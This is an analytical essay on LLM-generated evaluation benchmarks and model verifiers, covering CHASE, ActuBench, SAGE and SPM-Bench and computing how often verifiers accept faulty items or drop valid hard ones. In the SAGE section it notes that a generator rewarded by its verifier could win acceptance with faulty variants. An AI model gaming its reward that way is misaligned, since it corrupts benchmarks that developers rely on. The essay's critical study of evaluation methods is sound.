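Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, describe CHASE, a method that builds hard problems from easy steps. For mathematics, GPT-4o mini starts with a school word problem and adds a continuation that depends on its answer. If the answer is that Jack has four pens, the continuation might say that Jill has three times as many. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve each new step separately, and the system keeps the step only if both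 get the same answer as GPT-4o mini.

Patel and colleagues read 100 of the finished mathematics problems and found seven errors. When they had a model make existing problems more complex without these checks, 34 of 100 were faulty. They also found six errors in 100 questions about documents and three in 100 programming tasks, for which the checks included running the code.

A later selection step may have raised the share of faulty mathematics problems. To make the test harder, Patel and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the problems that GPT-4o mini could solve, which cut the set from about 1,500 to 500. If GPT-4o mini had solved none of the faulty problems, all of them would have remained, and their share would have risen from only about 2% to the 7% in the final set.

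### Having a model judge the question

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) generated exam questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions from Wikipedia notes, and OpenAI's o3 checked them for factual errors, ambiguity and missing assumptions, rejecting about three in five. Claude had one chance to repair each rejected question, and about three-quarters of the repaired versions passed a second check. About one in six questions overall still failed, but Schmidt kept them with a warning label.

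A high rejection rate does not show that the rejections were right, and Schmidt reports no review by actuaries. The benchmark consists of the 100 multiple-choice questions that were hardest for models in a pool of 200, and o3 matched the answer key on 98 of them. If questions that failed the second check are as common in the benchmark as in the pool, the benchmark contains about 17 of them, and o3 gave the expected answer to at least 15 questions that it had rejected as a verifier. Its objections to those questions were either mistaken or about faults that did not stop it from finding the expected answer.

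### How SAGE trains its verifier and generator

Li and colleagues designed SAGE to do most of the checking that people did for HellaSwag-Pro. Its verifier and generator are both versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The researchers trained the verifier on 10,096 HellaSwag-Pro variants that people had judged on whether each followed its rule, had a correct answer key and had only one right answer. They tested it on another 1,124 variants.

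The generator first learned to imitate 5,039 variants that people had accepted. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. For each seed and type of variant, it wrote eight candidates, and the verifier gave each a reward of 1 or 0. The training signal for candidate j was

Aⱼ = (reward of j − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

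If the verifier accepts six candidates and rejects two, each accepted candidate gets a value of about +0.58 and each rejected one about −1.73. Training then makes the generator more likely to write candidates like the accepted ones. If the verifier accepts all eight, every value is zero and the generator gets no training signal from them, even if some are invalid.

To build the benchmark, the generator wrote variants of HellaSwag questions until the verifier had accepted 2,400 of each of the seven types, or 16,800 in all.

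### What an accuracy of 90.2% means

The verifier agreed with the human verdict on 90.2% of the test variants. Most of those variants were valid, so a verifier that accepted everything would also have had a high agreement rate, which can be calculated from the published figures.

The verifier accepted 94.5% of the valid variants, a figure known as its recall (R). Its precision (P), the share of accepted variants that are valid, follows from the published F1 score of 94.3%, since F1 = 2PR / (P + R). This gives a precision of 94.1%. If v is the share of the test variants that are valid, the verifier's errors add up to

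1 − accuracy = v(1 − R) + vR(1/P − 1)

The first term covers valid variants that the verifier rejected, and the second covers invalid variants that it accepted. Solving for v, the valid share of the test set, gives about 86%. Accepting every variant would therefore have been right about 86% of the time, only about 4 points less than the trained verifier. The second term comes to about 5% of the test set, and about 14% of the set was invalid, so the verifier accepted roughly 35% of the invalid variants.

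The number of invalid variants left after filtering depends on how many there were at the start. The table applies the same error rates to two pools of 1,000 variants.

| Pool | Valid variants accepted | Invalid variants accepted | Invalid share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 857 valid, 143 invalid (like the test set) | 810 | 51 | 6% |
| 460 valid, 540 invalid | 435 | 192 | 31% |

A verifier's accuracy on one pool of questions therefore doesn't reliably indicate the quality of a filtered test built from another. The larger verifiers, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were about a point less accurate than the smallest one. Li and colleagues also trained a verifier to judge the three conditions separately and accept a variant only if it passed all three. By the same calculation, this verifier accepted about two-thirds of the invalid variants, although judging each condition separately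 might be expected to make it stricter.

The second pool in the table matches the HellaSwag-Pro candidates only if every candidate the annotators dropped was invalid. That is unlikely, because the annotators needed only 11,200 of the 24,260 candidates. They would have kept 46% even if all the candidates had been valid, so that figure is not a validity rate.

### A generator scored by its own verifier

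SAGE's verifier accepted 91.8% of the trained generator's variants, compared with 90.5% before reinforcement learning. That gain is about seven variants out of 561, which could easily be chance. Even a larger gain would be hard to interpret, because the generator was rewarded when the verifier accepted its variants. It could raise its acceptance rate by writing better variants or by writing faulty ones that the verifier wrongly accepts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

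A human check suggests that the verifier overlooks many faults. In a sample of 350 SAGE variants, 50 of each type, human reviewers found 86.6% valid, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 90%. If the verifier had made errors at the same rates as on its test set, a 91.8% acceptance rate would imply that about 98% of the accepted variants were valid.

If the 350 variants had all passed the filter, a rough calculation shows that the verifier did worse on SAGE's own output than on the test set. Out of 1,000 generated variants, it would reject 82 and accept 918, of which about 123 would be invalid by the human checkers' standard. Even if all 82 rejected variants were invalid, it would have accepted 123 of 205 invalid variants, or 60%, compared with 35% on the test set. The true figure could be somewhat lower if the faults are concentrated in the types that the verifier rejects most often. The human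 checkers may also have been stricter than the original annotators.

Li and colleagues describe SAGE's quality as comparable to that of HellaSwag-Pro, where a similar check approved 95 of 100 variants. They also compared how the two benchmarks rank seven models. The rankings by accuracy on the variants disagreed on three of the 21 pairs of models. Some disagreement was likely because the models' scores were all within 2.5 points of one another on each benchmark.

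The same seven models scored about 6 points lower on SAGE's variants than on HellaSwag-Pro's. If 13.4% of SAGE's variants and 5% of HellaSwag-Pro's are invalid, SAGE's extra invalid variants could account for at most about 3.6 of those points.

### Which types of variant are most often invalid

Li and colleagues also compared SAGE with Qwen2.5-Max, a much larger model that they prompted to write the same seven types of variant. Qwen2.5-Max's validity rates ranged from 98.6% for paraphrases to 45.6% for variants with a changed condition. SAGE scored higher on every type, but its scores are the percentages of variants that its own verifier accepted, out of about 80 per type.

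Li and colleagues do not state who judged the Qwen2.5-Max variants. It was most likely HellaSwag-Pro's human annotators, because Qwen-Max had written the candidates for that benchmark by the same method. The average of the seven rates, 85.8%, matches the share of valid variants in the human-labelled test set. But SAGE's verifier would also have accepted about 86% of that set, so the average does not show whether people or the verifier judged the variants. If people did, the Qwen2.5-Max variants were judged more strictly than SAGE's. If the verifier judged both, the comparison favours SAGE's generator, which was trained against that verifier.

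The next table compares these rates with the changes in Qwen2.5 72B's score on HellaSwag-Pro. The model scored about 72% on the seed questions under likelihood scoring. The last column shows the most that invalid variants could lower the score if nobody filtered them, assuming that the model never matches a faulty answer key.

| Variant type | Qwen2.5-Max variants judged valid | SAGE variants accepted by its verifier | Change in score from seeds | Largest loss from unfiltered faults |
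|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 98.6% | 98.8% | +14 points | 1 point |
| Put the sentences in order | 98.0% | 100% | −1 | 1 |
| Give the reason for the action | 97.7% | 100% | −5 | 2 |
| None of the above | 96.9% | 100% | −29 | 2 |
| Negated | 85.4% | 98.8% | −67 | 10 |
| Backward | 78.2% | 88.8% | −42 | 16 |
| Changed condition | 45.6% | 56.3% | −38 | 39 |

The three types with the most invalid variants also have the largest drops in score. Variants with changed conditions need the most caution, because without a filter, faulty ones could account for the entire drop. At its test-set error rates, SAGE's verifier would still leave about 31% of these variants invalid, enough to lower scores by about 22 points. Without a filter, faulty variants could explain a little over a third of the drop for backward variants. They could explain only about a sixth for negated variants, so the scoring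 method matters more there.

People had already filtered HellaSwag-Pro, so faults probably explain much less of its actual drops. The last column is a better guide to what can go wrong when a developer relies on a generator alone.

The 96.9% for the "none of the above" type also needs caution. SAGE's verifier accepted every variant of this type in the sample of about 80, but human checkers found that this type and the changed-conditions type followed their rules less often than the others. Li and colleagues argue that such variants are still useful because they are challenging. They may be useful for the test as a whole, but a variant that breaks its rule cannot show how well a model handles the change it was meant to test.

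### Ratings without an expert answer

Some developers have models rate a finished test. For *SPM-Bench*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write 2,703 questions about microscope images from scientific papers. Four other models then rated 200 of the questions from 1 to 5 on scientific accuracy, clarity, answer options, answer correctness and overall quality.

The models' average ratings of the same questions ran from 3.86 for GPT-5.5 to 4.71 for Qwen 3.6 Max. The text gives Qwen's average as 4.74, but that is its rating for overall quality alone. Without an expert's verdict, nobody can tell whether GPT-5.5's ratings were too low or Qwen's too high. Xiao and colleagues still call the results strong evidence of near-expert quality.

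An average rating also doesn't show what share of the answer keys are wrong. GPT-5.5's ratings for answer correctness averaged 4.03. It might have rated nearly every key 4, which a developer could accept, or about a quarter of them 1 and the rest 5, which would be unacceptable.

The raters may also have accepted the keys too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated answer correctness at 4.72, but when it took the test, its answers exactly matched the key on only 65.4% of the questions. It may recognise correct answers that it cannot find, or it may accept wrong keys that look plausible. To separate these explanations, experts would need to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key. Adding deliberately wrong keys would show how often each model accepts them.

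Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, had eight models write questions, answer them and grade one another without human adjudication. Scores within the OpenAI family were 9 points higher than scores outside it. One mathematics question, which the paper presents as novel and professional-level, concerns a series whose nth term is (−1)ᵏ/nˢ, where k is the sum of the base-3 digits of n. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 failed the question because it used a kind of product formula that does not apply to the series.

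But all powers of 3 are odd, so a number and the sum of its base-3 digits are always both even or both odd. The series is therefore −1 + 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ + …, a standard series closely related to the Riemann zeta function, and it does have a product formula of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 may still have used the formula incorrectly. The example shows that a question can easily look more original than it is, and that a specialist needs to check even a researcher's explanation of a model's failure.

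### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second verifier helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two verifiers each accept 35% of invalid items and 94.5% of valid ones, and a developer keeps only the items that both accept. If 54% of the original items are invalid, filtering with one verifier would leave a set in which 31% are invalid. Using both would reduce that to about 14% if their errors were independent, but only to about 25% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6, so most of the benefit of the second verifier would be lost.

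Choosing verifiers from different companies offers limited protection against shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in an analysis of 71 models that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points, although two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Accurate models also tend to share more mistakes, so a strong verifier may catch more faults overall than a weak one but still miss those that a strong generator also misses.

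*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studied a different task, forecasting, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. With errors this correlated, averaging three equally good models helps about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The figure probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is, because an unpredictable event surprises every forecaster in the same way. Test questions with known answers don't have this problem.

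Developers can measure shared mistakes on a set of questions with trusted answer keys. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples several answers from each of two models and pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counts how often both models give the same wrong answer. The best verifier for a generator is accurate and scores low on this measure, even if another verifier is slightly more accurate.

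### Good questions that filters remove

A filter that keeps an item only when a model's answer matches the key discards valid items that the model cannot solve. Suppose a pool contains 500 easy and 500 hard items, all valid, and the model solves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The filter keeps 475 easy and 200 hard items, so the share of hard items falls from 50% to about 30%. If two such models with independent errors must both match the key, the share falls to about 15%.

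In CHASE, the two models that verified the individual steps of the mathematics problems scored only 56.6% and 53.4% on the finished problems. If Patel and colleagues had kept only the problems that both models solved, they would have lost at least 46% of the set. Most of the discarded problems would have been valid, since only about 7% of the set was faulty. Checking one easy step at a time avoided this loss because the verifiers never had to solve the full, harder problem.

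Agreement filters can also make hard items look more faulty than they are. *SPARQ* (2025) counted a generated problem as valid if Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same answer as the generator. Problems that the solver got right more often were more likely to count as valid. The method itself produces some of this relationship, because a hard problem that Gemini gets wrong counts as invalid even when its answer key is correct. Training on the harder problems did not reduce performance, although more of them had counted as invalid.

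*Synthesis by Design* (2025) checked its results on a subset of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had answered correctly. This subset excludes every valid question that both models got wrong, and it inflates their scores. Checking questions by running programs can also remove valid ones if a model has to write the solution or the tests. *InfoSynth* (2026) filtered out some programming problems with several interacting constraints, which models struggled to handle, and others for which models found the right formula but failed to produce numerical test cases.

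The only direct way to measure how many good items a filter discards is to have people examine the rejected ones. *PADMÉ* (2026) did this for pairs of records of AI agents at work, with a label marking the better record in each pair. Filtering raised the share of labels that people agreed with from 73.3% to 84.6%. But people also agreed with the label on 14 of the 36 pairs that the first model judge rejected, so more than a third of those rejections were mistaken. The annotators' confidence hardly changed after filtering, which suggests that the filter did not simply remove the difficult pairs. *pdfQA* (2026) likewise describes its filter, which removed 20.4% of generated questions about documents, as "rather conservative".

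Developers can reduce the loss by using more than a single verdict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for training questions that compares a strong model with a weak one. It keeps a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher, or if the weak model never succeeds. This removes questions on which the weak model does better, which often have a plausible but wrong answer key. The filter keeps hard questions, but also questions with a wrong key that neither model ever matches, so other checks have to catch those.

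Patel and colleagues suggest sorting questions by how several outside models answer them. A developer would keep a question if at least two models match the answer key and the others do not agree on a different answer, and discard it if most models agree on another answer. If the models all give different answers and none matches the key, a person would examine the question. Hard valid questions and badly written ones are most difficult to tell apart in this last group. The rule can still discard a valid question when most models make the same mistake, so people should also check a random sample of the discarded questions.
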